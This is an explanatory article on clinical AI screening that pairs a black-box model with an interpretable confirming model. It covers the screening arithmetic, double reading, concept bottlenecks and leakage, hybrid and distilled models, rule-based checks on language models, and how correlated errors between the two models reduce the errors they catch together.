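# Screening with a black-box model and confirming with an interpretable one in clinical AI: how disagreements reach clinicians and what the evidence shows

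## What does it mean to screen with one model and confirm with another?

Medical screening means testing large numbers of people, most of them healthy, to find the few who have a disease before it does them serious harm. Familiar examples include mammograms, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays, all of which computer models can now read. Most of these models are deep neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled images. People cannot follow how these networks get from an image to an answer, so one cautious way to use them is with a second model. The neural network acts as the screening model and reads every patient's test, set to miss as few cases as possible. A confirming model, whose reasoning a clinician can read, then checks the result. If the two models disagree, a clinician looks at the case.

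### One patient's scan

Suppose a woman with diabetes has her retina photographed at a routine check. Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which usually causes no symptoms in its early stage. The screening model gives her photograph a score between 0 and 1, and the clinic counts the result as positive if the score reaches a preset value, called the operating threshold. If the threshold is 0.10 and her score is 0.31, her result is positive, but nobody can explain why the model gave her photograph that score.

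The photograph then goes to the confirming model. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that could fill this role. It divides the photograph into overlapping squares of 33 by 33 pixels, scores each square for signs of disease, and averages the scores to reach its result. A clinician can view the highest-scoring squares and check whether they contain the small bleeds and swollen vessels typical of retinopathy. Suppose hardly any square in this woman's photograph scores above zero and the result is negative. The models disagree, so an ophthalmologist gets the photograph and both results, and decides. In the simplest version of the design, no person would have looked at her photograph if both models had returned a negative.

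Djoumessi and colleagues compared their model with a standard deep network rather than using one to screen and the other to confirm. The two performed about equally well.

### Why a sensitive model raises so many false alarms

Suppose 10,000 people are screened and 100 of them have the disease, a prevalence of 1%. A model with 95% sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who get a positive result) finds 95 of the 100 and misses 5. If its specificity (the share of people without the disease who get a negative result) is 90%, it also flags 10% of the 9,900 people without the disease, which is 990 false alarms. Of the 1,085 people flagged, 95 have the disease, so the model's positive predictive value (the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease) is under 9%. Its negative predictive value (the chance that a person with a negative result does not have the disease)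 is 99.9%.

If lowering the threshold to miss fewer cases increases sensitivity to 99% and reduces specificity to 80%, the model finds four more patients but produces 990 more false alarms. The difference is this large because healthy people outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1, so each percentage point of sensitivity gained finds one more patient, while each point of specificity lost adds 99 false alarms.

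Prevalence alone can change what a positive result means. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite a German public health institute's example of a rapid coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Its positive predictive value is 81.6% when 10% of people are infected, but 2.0% when 0.05% are. People, including doctors, find this hard. When Hefter and colleagues gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students, at least 65% of the participants answered each one wrongly.

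In practice, lowering a model's threshold to miss fewer cases can cause many more false alarms. Kian Ara, Kubíček and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, tested a network that looks for a sign of severe eye disease in premature infants. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 18 of 51 affected images and raised one false alarm among 47 unaffected images. At a threshold of 0.0184, which the researchers had picked beforehand to favour sensitivity, it missed one and raised 25 false alarms. The images came from only eight infants, so the exact rates deserve little weight. More than half of the images were positive. At 1% prevalence, the lower threshold's rates would mean about 5,270 false alarms and 98 cases found per 10,000 people.

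*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, of software made by a company that employs two of the researchers. The thresholds were meant to catch 99% of cases. Among 6,881 retinal photographs, the software caught 327 of 329 blocked retinal veins, with 492 false alarms. For diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration, it caught only about 93% of cases, although those thresholds were also meant to catch 99%. A threshold that achieves a given sensitivity on one collection of images may well not achieve it on the next.

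A model that separates ill from healthy people badly can reach high sensitivity only by flagging so many healthy people that it is no longer useful for screening. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* reports on models that predict which patients' treatment is failing to suppress the virus. Treatment was failing in 6.5% of the patients. With the threshold set for at least 95% sensitivity, one model flagged 6,676 of 6,677 people.

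### Black boxes, readable models and explanations

The confirming model is meant to separate the screening model's false alarms from real cases in a way a clinician can inspect.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black-box model as a function that is too complicated for any human to understand or that its owner keeps secret. An inherently interpretable model has a form that lets people read what it computes, such as a points score, a short list of rules or a sum of visible local evidence. A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that another method produces afterwards. In medical imaging, it is usually a heatmap, a coloured overlay meant to show which regions mattered most.

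Rudin argues that any post hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. The user cannot tell where the explanation is wrong. Heatmaps also leave out most of what a doctor would want to know, because they show which parts of an image affected the network's output but not how. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog for which the heatmap supporting "Siberian husky" looks much the same as the one supporting "transverse flute".

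Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, distinguish plausible explanations, which fit what a clinician expects, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model computed. A heatmap can highlight the tumour and still be unfaithful, and nobody can detect this by looking at it. They describe an experiment in which researchers progressively scrambled a network's learned parameters, and several popular explanation methods still produced similar heatmaps. Training a network to produce better-looking heatmaps doesn't obviously make them more faithful either. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), a brain-tumour classifier was trained to produce more consistent heatmaps. Its heatmaps located the tumour more accurately but did not consistently improve on three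 measures of faithfulness.

The retinopathy model of Djoumessi and colleagues avoids this problem because its map of scores is a step in the calculation. The map also has the separate advantage of being plausible, since 96% of the regions it highlighted contained a real lesion. But the model is only partly interpretable, because a deep network still produces the score for each square. A clinician can see which squares counted and by how much, but not why a given square scored high.

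In a two-model design, the confirming model learns from diagnoses and reaches its own result, so its disagreement is some evidence that the screening model is wrong. An explanation of the screening model should not be treated as the second model. Some explanations are models, but they are built to imitate the black box. If one departs from the black box, the explanation is poor, and the clinician has learned nothing about the patient.

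Rudin's argument also raises the question of why anyone should keep the black box if an interpretable model is just as accurate. Rudin denies that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, and reports never having met a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. The best reply is that two models are worth having if they make different mistakes, which has to be tested.

### Four pairs of results, and what to do with them

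Two models that each return positive or negative can produce four pairs of results.

| Screening model | Confirming model | If the patient has the disease | If the patient does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Both right | Agreed error: a shared false alarm |
| Positive | Negative | The confirming model missed it | The confirming model caught a false alarm |
| Negative | Positive | The confirming model caught a miss | The confirming model raised a false alarm |
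| Negative | Negative | Agreed error: a shared miss | Both right |

Only the disagreements, in the middle two rows, alert anyone. *Mamba-Bi-LSTM with SHAP-Guided Iterative Refinement for Multimodal ARDS Diagnosis* tested two AI systems on 3,742 cases of possible acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. The systems disagreed on 358 cases, which were flagged for clinical review, and the primary system was right on 87.4% of these. Based on the accuracy figures for the remaining cases, roughly 260 of about 300 errors occurred where the two systems agreed, and so raised no alert.

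Whether all four pairs can occur depends on which patients the confirming model reads. In a serial design, it reads only the patients the screening model flagged. In a parallel design, both models read everyone. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that when the first test in a series misses a case, the patient never gets the second test, however good it is. A serial design therefore cannot produce the pair in the table's third row.

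Serial testing is still standard in medicine. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* gives HIV as the best-known case, where a highly sensitive test comes first and a highly specific one confirms the result. Part of the appeal is that the second test can be slow or expensive, because few people need it. That reason applies less to software, which costs little to run on everyone. But a parallel design takes up clinicians' time. At the 97.7% specificity that Djoumessi and colleagues report, a confirming model reading all 9,900 healthy people in the example above would raise about 228 false alarms of its own, some of them on people already flagged. It could catch at most 5 more patients, the ones the screening model missed.

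A clinic also needs a routing rule for patients on whom the models disagree. The rule can be to refer the patient for further examination, clear the patient, or ask a clinician to decide.

Fanshawe and colleagues use the term "believe the positive" for the rule of referring every patient on whom the models disagree. This rule misses the fewest cases, but in a serial design it makes the confirming model pointless, because every patient the screening model flags is referred anyway.

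Clearing the patient whenever the confirming model is negative ("believe the negative") sharply reduces false alarms, but it may also reduce the number of cases found. The retinopathy model had a sensitivity of 70.9% for disease that included the mildest stage. At that rate it would miss 29 of the 100 patients with disease in the example. The screening model would already have missed at most 5 of those, so the rule would cancel at least 24 of the 95 correct referrals, with no clinician involved. A lower threshold for the confirming model would reduce that loss but let more false alarms through.

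Asking a clinician to resolve disagreements avoids both outcomes but gives the clinician more work. With the same figures, a serial design would produce between 790 and 1,020 disagreements, of which 24 to 29 would be patients with the disease. The clinician would therefore have to review most of the 1,085 people initially flagged. The better the confirming model is at contradicting false alarms, the more disagreements there are to review.

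### Double reading in breast screening

Radiologists have worked with a human version of this arrangement for decades. In double reading, two people read each mammogram, and a further review, called arbitration, settles the cases on which they disagree. The NHS guidance for England, *Breast screening* (2024), makes double reading mandatory and leaves the details of arbitration to each service, which may use a third reader or a small panel. Services with a high recall rate may also arbitrate cases that both readers flagged. In Sweden, according to *VAI-B*, a case goes to a consensus discussion whenever either radiologist flags it. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* describes three options in the Netherlands: the second reader may look again knowing the first reader's decision, the two may seek consensus, or an independent third reader may decide.

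Each centre's rule for which cases go to arbitration makes a large difference to the workload. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied two London centres. With two human readers, the centre that arbitrated only disagreements sent 3.9% of women to arbitration, while the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall sent 11.3%.

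The English guidance states that an arbitrator can increase only specificity, not sensitivity. This is because an arbitrator sees only women whom at least one reader wanted to recall. In the all-human arm of the study by Warren and colleagues, arbitration raised specificity from 91.3% to 96.5% and lowered sensitivity from 55.7% to 48.0%. (Both sensitivities look low because the researchers also counted cancers found only during 39 months of follow-up.) A clinician who reviews disagreements between two models can likewise increase only specificity.

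The precedent is also loose because human readers often don't work independently. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) examined 83,265 Scottish screening examinations in which the second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers were more likely to agree with a first reader who was more experienced than they were. Two models that run separately can't influence each other this way, though they may share errors for other reasons, such as being trained on the same images.

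The disagreements also differ in kind, because two radiologists try to do the same job to the same standard, while a screening model is deliberately set to over-call. For blocked retinal veins, Baek and colleagues found that pairs of human readers disagreed on 0.2–0.3% of photographs, while the high-sensitivity software and a human reader disagreed on 7.3%. An arbitrator used to rare and difficult cases would instead see many more cases, most of them easy false alarms.

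Most studies of AI in double reading replace one of the two human readers with a model. They therefore test disagreements between a model and a person, and a person still reads every image. In a design with two models, nobody reads the images on which the models agree. Many of the double-reading studies also simulate arbitration. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* used the recorded arbitration decision where there was one, and otherwise the original second reader's opinion. Baek and colleagues likewise used labels that a further specialist had recorded without seeing the software's result. Warren and colleagues had 22 readers arbitrate afresh, but the cases were either disagreements between the software and a person or recalls that both had proposed.

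## What kind of interpretable model can serve as the check?

Several types of model can serve as the confirming model, and how easily a clinician can follow one depends largely on its input. A calculation on a few named facts about a patient is far easier to follow than one on a photograph.

### Points and rules

In a points score, each feature of the patient is worth a fixed number of points, and the result is positive if the total reaches a cut-off. Suppose a score for retinopathy gave 2 points for more than ten years of diabetes, 2 for poorly controlled blood sugar and 1 for high blood pressure, with a cut-off of 3. A woman with twelve years of diabetes and high blood pressure would score 3, and her doctor could redo the sum by hand.

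A sparse regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, describe two ways to keep such a model readable: limit the number of features with nonzero weights, or require the weights to be whole numbers.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in a fixed order, ending with a default result. The first rule that fits the patient decides the result. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) gives a closely related example, a set of rules learned from heart-disease records. The rules predict disease in anyone under 35 whose maximum heart rate is 178 or more, and in anyone with a certain combination of cholesterol level and two other test results. If neither rule applies, they predict no disease in anyone over 40 whose chest pain is not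 of one particular type. A cardiologist would probably object to the first rule, because healthy young people often reach that heart rate during exercise. If a deep network had learned the same rule, the cardiologist could not object to it because it would not be visible.

Finding a good rule list is hard because there are so many possible lists. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) explains how the CORELS algorithm does it. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time, looking for the list with the lowest sum of error rate and a small penalty per rule. For each unfinished list, it counts the errors the existing rules make and adds those no further rule could avoid, which arise when patients with identical features have different diagnoses. If even that minimum is worse than the best complete list so far, the algorithm discards every list that begins this way.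 The final list is provably the best for the training data and the candidate rules.

Scoring systems and rule-based models need named features, but an image contains only pixels. They can therefore check an image model only if they use other information about the patient or if findings are first extracted from the image.

### Findings first, diagnosis second

A concept bottleneck model takes the second route. A deep network looks for findings clinicians already use, called concepts, and a simple model then predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, built one that grades retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe).

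One of their test photographs showed an eye with grade 4 disease. The network first gave the photograph a score for each of six findings: tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeds, hard deposits, soft deposits, abnormal small vessels within the retina, and neovascularisation, the growth of new vessels. A logistic regression then computed a total for each grade:

total for a grade = constant + (weight 1 × score 1) + … + (weight 6 × score 6)

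The grade with the highest total became the result. The network had missed the new vessels, which occur only at grade 4, so the regression returned grade 3. A clinician reading the six scores could see where this went wrong. When the researchers replaced the score for new vessels with a value meaning "present", the regression returned grade 4.

In a two-model design, this error might never reach a clinician. If the clinic compares the models only on whether to refer the patient, grades 3 and 4 both count as positive, so the models would agree if the screening model also returned a positive.

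The overall results were mixed. The table gives them for test images from the collection the researchers used to train the bottleneck. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each grade, so rare grades count as much as common ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deep network | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Concept bottleneck | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| Bottleneck, wrong findings corrected on all images | 54.0% | 59.0% |
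| Bottleneck, wrong findings corrected only on wrongly graded images | 64.6% | 69.4% |

On a mixed test set from four collections, the bottleneck's accuracy was 24.8%, compared with 81.2% for the standard network, probably because labels were scarce. Only one collection, of 1,842 photographs, had labels for all six findings, and just 49 of those photographs showed new vessels. A confirming model that did this badly on another clinic's photographs would often disagree with the screening model, mostly because of its own errors.

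The result in the last row of the table depends on knowing in advance which images the model had graded wrongly, so it supports letting clinicians correct findings less strongly than it appears to. The last two rows differ mainly in what happened to the images the model had graded correctly. Correcting the findings on those images seems to have changed the grade from right to wrong for about one image in ten.

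### Concept leakage

True findings could make a diagnosis worse, possibly because a finding's score can carry more information than the finding itself. For example, a score of 0.9 for bleeds, rather than 0.7, might reflect the number of bleeds or which camera took the photograph, and the regression can use either. Researchers call this "concept leakage".

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above what the best possible predictor could achieve from the true findings. It also warns that human corrections can lower a leaky model's accuracy, because replacing a score with the true finding removes any other information the score carried. This is a plausible explanation for Storås and Sundgaard's result, but they did not measure leakage. The severity of retinopathy depends on the amount of each abnormality as well as its presence, and correcting a score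 to "present" removes any information about the amount.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the diagnosis from leakage about other findings. It also describes a more direct route, a bypass in some designs that lets the final step use the image as well as the findings. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on measures of the first two kinds of leakage. The design with the best scores, close to zero on both, predicts the diagnosis from the image rather than from its findings. A low leakage score therefore doesn't guarantee that the findings on the screen contributed to the result.

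*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to convert each score to yes or no before the final step. This prevents the model from encoding extra information in the decimals, but it also removes legitimate information, such as the number of bleeds. Longer lists of findings may also help. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) includes one hypothesis that leakage occurs because a short list can't cover everything useful in the image, so the model learns to encode the rest in the existing scores.

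Leakage is a particular problem for a confirming model because a leaky bottleneck can rely on the same camera artefact as the screening model while showing the clinician a list of plausible findings.

### Prototypes and patches

During training, a prototype model picks out small pieces of images as typical examples, and it judges a new image by how closely parts of it resemble them. *This actually looks like that* (2024) applies the idea to drusen, fatty deposits under the retina that are visible in cross-sectional scans. The model, Proto-BagNet, has five prototypes for scans with drusen and five for scans without. It compares each prototype with patches of the scan 33 pixels across and averages its five best matches. The result depends on these averages, and the clinician sees the matching patches next to the prototypes.

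Proto-BagNet's small patches are its main improvement on ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype model. ProtoPNet was built on a standard deep network, in which each position can draw on a large part of the image, so the patch on display may not be what the model compared. Proto-BagNet performed about as well as ProtoPNet and standard networks. But it still uses a deep network to compute similarity, and two patches may match for a reason no ophthalmologist would accept.

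The patch-evidence network of Djoumessi and colleagues uses no prototypes and averages a disease score over all the squares. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) extends this approach to produce a separate map of evidence for each grade of retinopathy, in the same calculation as the result. It also adds a component that lets distant parts of the photograph influence one another's scores. This helps with signs that can be interpreted only in context, but a high score in one spot may now partly reflect other parts of the photograph.

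### Dividing the cases instead of checking them

Much of the research on pairing an interpretable model with a black box concerns a different arrangement, the hybrid interpretable model. A gate sends each case to either the interpretable part or the black box, which then decides it. Wang's heart-disease rules are part of such a model, and patients who fit none of the rules go to the black box. Wang compares this to a hospital where a resident or nurse handles textbook cases and calls in experienced doctors for the rest.

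Wang and Lin define a hybrid's transparency as the share of cases that the interpretable part handles. If the interpretable part handles 300 of 1,000 cases, transparency is 0.3. Transparency ranges from 0 for a pure black box to 1 for a fully interpretable model.

The share of cases that a hybrid model can decide with interpretable rules, without losing accuracy, varies widely between datasets. Wang's rules could replace the black boxes in 61–91% of cases on data about young people's exposure to violence, credit-card defaults and reoffending. On hospital readmissions of patients with diabetes, they could do so in only 10–26% of cases, even though the black boxes were right only 64% of the time.

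Ferry and colleagues distinguish two orders of training. In the post-black-box approach, developers train the black box on all the data and then fit the rules around it. They minimise the error rate of the whole system, plus a penalty for each rule and another for the share of cases left to the black box. Because the black box's answers are already known, the rules can cover cases that it gets wrong. In the pre-black-box approach, developers first fit rules to handle the cases that are easy to decide. They then train the black box with extra weight on the remaining cases, so that it specialises in them. The drawback is that the division is then fixed, and neither part can correct the other's mistakes.

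Developers also need control over the split. Ferry and colleagues found that two earlier methods could produce very different levels of transparency from the same settings when only the random numbers used in training changed. Their method, which extends CORELS, lets the user set a minimum level of transparency.

A hybrid cannot serve as the check because it gives each patient a result from only one of its models, so no disagreement can arise to send a case to a clinician. Difficult cases, for which a second opinion would be most valuable, get only the black box. Splitting patients this way may also be unfair. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, tested four hybrid methods on three standard datasets and found that the gate could send some demographic groups mostly to the black box and others mostly to the rules. Adding a constraint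 during training narrowed this gap between groups with little loss of accuracy.

A clinic could use a hybrid model as a check by running the black box on every patient and comparing its result with the rule's wherever a rule applies. Transparency would then be the share of patients the rules cover, and so can check. At the transparency Wang found for diabetes readmissions, at least 74% of patients would go unchecked.

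### Why the confirming model should not imitate the screening model

A convenient way to get an interpretable model is to train it to copy a deep network. *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (2015) did this with decision trees, which learned to match the probabilities a network had assigned to patients. One advantage of copying is that the network can label as many cases as the developers like. Its outputs can also be less noisy than the original labels, as *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out, so a copy sometimes does better than the same model trained on the original data.

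But training a confirming model to copy the screening model defeats the purpose of confirmation. The training minimises the difference between the two models' outputs and doesn't use the patients' diagnoses. Suppose the screening model has learned to rely on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. For example, it might treat any X-ray from a portable machine as likely pneumonia, because the sickest patients are X-rayed in bed. A copy that learns the same shortcut gets a better training score than one that doesn't.

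Experiments show that a model trained to imitate another can pick up its biases. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) describes a face classifier that performed fairly across racial groups when it learned from its own balanced data. After it imitated a more accurate but biased teacher, its overall accuracy rose, but it improved less on the group on which the teacher did badly than on the others. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that the imitating model can even amplify a bias that remains in its teacher.

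Close agreement with the black box is also not evidence that the interpretable model is accurate on patients. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a simple model closely matched a neural network's predictions of medical insurance costs but underperformed at predicting the actual costs.

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds a concept bottleneck with the help of a black-box teacher. In each round, the method finds the inputs on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher and adds a concept that covers something the teacher uses and the bottleneck does not yet include. It can stop once the bottleneck is nearly as accurate as the teacher. The resulting lists of concepts are short and readable, and the method may be a good way to build a replacement for the black box. But the bottleneck would be a poor check on the teacher, because the method works by removing disagreements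 between them. Stammer and colleagues advise having a person review the concepts for shortcuts.

An interpretable model that imitates the black box can still be useful before a system goes into service, because it has the same faults as the original. *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes how to extract several interpretable models from a black box, identify from their rules which shortcut the black box relies on, and retrain it to remove the shortcut. The developers then repeat the extraction to confirm that the shortcut is gone.

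The alternatives to imitation are different labels, different inputs and rules that clinicians write.

Training the confirming model on real diagnoses is a first step, but it is not enough if both models learn from the same images. Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, trained small networks to copy larger ones that could distinguish five kinds of wading bird. They pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of each training picture, with a different digit for each kind of bird. The larger networks had never learned to use the digits and stayed at least 97% accurate when the digits no longer matched the birds. The small networks that copied only the larger networks' outputs fell from 90–92% accuracy to 24–46%, where guessing would give 20%, because they had learned the shortcut from the pictures. A confirming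 model trained on real diagnoses could do the same with any artefact in a hospital's images. Labels for individual findings probably offer better protection, since an artefact that correlates with the diagnosis need not correlate with each finding, but such labels are scarce.

A confirming model with different inputs, such as blood tests and medical history, is unaffected by an artefact in the image, but it will be less accurate if those inputs are less informative about the disease. Wang illustrates how large the loss can be with an example about appeals for donations towards medical bills. A network that used a week of daily data predicted with 96% accuracy whether an appeal would fail. When rules that used only the information available at launch replaced the network in 82% of cases, accuracy fell to 77%. A confirming model that much less accurate than the screening model would be wrong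 in most of their disagreements.

Clinician-written rules are not learned from data, so they cannot pick up a shortcut from it, but they cover only what clinicians thought to write down. The next section calculates how far any of these measures reduces the errors that two models share.

### Rules that check language models

Most recent work on hand-written rules concerns language models, whose output is text that software can compare with a list of requirements. These rules often check something narrower than the diagnosis. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) uses fixed rules to check a text classifier's confidence, whether the recorded symptoms support its diagnosis, and whether the language of the record appears reliable. The rules either accept the diagnosis or defer the case for review, and never propose a different diagnosis. *Toward Guarantees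 for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) uses a logic program and a knowledge base audited by clinicians to test whether the diagnoses in an AI-written radiology report follow from the findings in the same report. This improved precision, but somewhat fewer cases were found. If the model misses a tumour and omits it from the findings, the report will still pass as long as its diagnoses follow from the findings it lists.

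*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of rules that clinicians control. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology decided on four requirements for a mental-health chatbot's replies. A reply to someone in crisis must include a recognised crisis resource, and a reply to someone with at least moderate symptoms must refer them to a professional. No reply may give a dose for a medication it names, and none may encourage self-harm or disordered eating.

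The system first establishes sixteen facts about the conversation, such as whether the user mentions a means of suicide. It then applies the rules to those facts, and identical facts always give the same verdict. The researchers used a logic solver to prove seven properties of the rules and checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts.

The first step is much less transparent. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, supplies fifteen of the sixteen facts, and the other comes from a text search for the US crisis and emergency numbers, 988 and 911. A clinician can therefore see which facts led to a verdict but not why the language model marked them as true. A concept bottleneck has the same structure and the same weakness.

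Lyu and colleagues compared this system with the same language model acting as a judge, with the same rules in its instructions. The two reached the same outcome on only 104 of 294 conversations, and no clinician settled the disagreements. The judge called for adding a crisis resource to 55 of the 65 replies that already contained one of the two numbers. When asked only whether the reply contained a crisis resource, the same model answered yes for 54 of those 55. The rule-based system cannot make this mistake because its text search overrides the model.

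The judge raised fewer false alarms than the rules. According to the clinicians' labels, it wrongly required a crisis resource in 23 of 81 conversations, compared with 39 for the rules. Each missed 2 of the 13 real violations.

The weakness of the first step became clear when the team revised the rules. On 500 borderline prompts that the team had held back for testing, the share of replies the system blocked rose from 6.0% to 16.0%. The rise came mainly from rewording the questions to the language model, which then returned "undetermined" more often. The system treats an undetermined fact as the more dangerous possibility. The revised rules changed only one outcome when applied to the old facts. Sending every conversation with an undetermined fact to a person instead would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500. Because the facts were on record, the team could trace the problem to its source,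 which is an advantage over the judge. The team concluded that the system was not ready for use, since only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) avoided the extraction step by having the language models fill in structured entries, with fields for certainty, date and source. Six models carried out simulated tasks, such as preparing the radiology part of a cancer case discussion, and some of the files contained misleading documents. Eleven fixed rules checked each entry before it went into the record, such as whether the source it cited existed and was up to date. A second language model could then check the entries that passed. Blocked entries went back to the model that wrote them rather than to a clinician.

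Without these checks, 19.4% of attempts led to at least one serious error. The rules alone reduced this to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance, and adding the second model reduced it to 13.2%. About two thirds of the blocks were unnecessary, with or without the second model. With both checks in place, a serious error still got through in 41 of the 170 attempts that had at least one justified block.

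The rules could establish where a statement came from but not whether it was right. In one scenario, a transfer letter from another hospital named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. The letter was in the patient's file, so an entry that repeated its mistake could cite a real source.

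## Which errors do two models catch together, and which do they miss?

How many errors two models can catch together depends on how accurate each one is and how often both are wrong about the same person.

### If the models err independently

Suppose 10,000 people attend screening and 100 of them have the disease. The screening model has 97% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the confirming model has 85% and 92%. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so the confirming model is equally likely to miss a patient whether the screening model caught or missed them, and the same goes for false alarms. Among people with the disease, and among those without it, the probability of each pair of results is then the product of the two models' individual probabilities. In the table, Se and Sp stand for sensitivity and specificity, with 1 for the screening model and 2 for the confirming model.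 The counts are averages over many such groups, so they include fractions of a person.

| Screening model | Confirming model | Probability if diseased | Out of 100 diseased | Probability if healthy | Out of 9,900 healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Se1 × Se2 | 82.45 | (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2) | 158.4 |
| Positive | Negative | Se1 × (1 − Se2) | 14.55 | (1 − Sp1) × Sp2 | 1,821.6 |
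| Negative | Positive | (1 − Se1) × Se2 | 2.55 | Sp1 × (1 − Sp2) | 633.6 |
| Negative | Negative | (1 − Se1) × (1 − Se2) | 0.45 | Sp1 × Sp2 | 7,286.4 |

In a serial design, the confirming model assesses only the 2,077 people the screening model flagged. It disagrees on 1,836 of them, about 15 of whom have the disease. Clinicians review these 1,836 people instead of all 2,077, so the confirming model saves only about 12% of the reviews. The saving comes entirely from the 241 people both models flag, whom the clinic refers without review, and 158 of them are healthy. Nobody reviews the 3 patients the screening model missed.

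A veto would remove all 1,836 reviews and lose the 15 patients. The sensitivity of the whole system would fall from 97% to 82%.

In a parallel design, the confirming model also assesses the 7,923 people the screening model passed as healthy, and it classifies 636 of them as positive. This raises the number of reviews to about 2,472. The clinician then sees 2.55 of the 3 patients the screening model missed, with roughly 250 extra reviews for each one. Both models still miss 0.45 patients per 10,000 people, which would be an excellent result if the independence assumption were true.

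### What shared errors change

If some patients are hard for both models, the models will be wrong together more often than the products above imply. Statisticians handle this with a covariance term, as in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*. Among diseased patients, the covariance is the amount by which the true probability that both models are positive exceeds Se1 × Se2. Neither model's own sensitivity changes, so the other three probabilities have to adjust. Writing c for the covariance:

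- both positive: Se1 × Se2 + c
- only the screening model positive: Se1 × (1 − Se2) − c
- only the confirming model positive: (1 − Se1) × Se2 − c
- both negative: (1 − Se1) × (1 − Se2) + c

The two models' results have a separate covariance among healthy people, which likewise adds to the probability of each kind of agreement and subtracts from the probability of each kind of disagreement.

The covariance cannot exceed the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product, because a larger value would make one of the probabilities negative. In the example, the limit is 0.85 − 0.8245 = 0.0255. The next table shows what happens to the 100 diseased patients.

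| Result for diseased patients | Independent errors | Covariance 0.02 | Maximum, 0.0255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 82.45 | 84.45 | 85 |
| Only screening model positive | 14.55 | 12.55 | 12 |
| Only confirming model positive | 2.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Both negative (agreed miss) | 0.45 | 2.45 | 3 |

Even a correlation of about 0.33, which corresponds to a covariance of 0.02, raises the agreed misses from 0.45 to 2.45. The confirming model still catches 85% of diseased patients overall, but only 18% of those the screening model missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among patients the first one caught and less sensitive among those it missed. With this correlation, the parallel design needs about 1,150 extra reviews for each additional patient found, instead of 250.

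The clinic would not notice any of this from its workload. The total number of disagreements falls from 2,472 to 2,468.

When the confirming model can veto the first model's referrals, shared errors among diseased patients slightly raise the system's sensitivity, because the confirming model cancels fewer correct referrals. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives the sensitivity when both tests must be positive as the product of their sensitivities (Se1 × Se2) plus the covariance. In the example, the covariance raises sensitivity from 82.45% to 84.45%. The same shared errors lower sensitivity in a parallel design, where one positive result is enough.

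Shared errors among healthy people can also mislead a clinic by making the serial design appear to save more reviews. With a covariance of 0.03 (the limit here is 0.064), the number of healthy people whom both models flag rises from 158 to 455, and the clinic refers all of them without review. The serial design then needs about 1,539 reviews, and the apparent saving rises from 12% to 26%. A clinic that chose its confirming model by the number of reviews it saved could easily pick one that repeats the screening model's false alarms.

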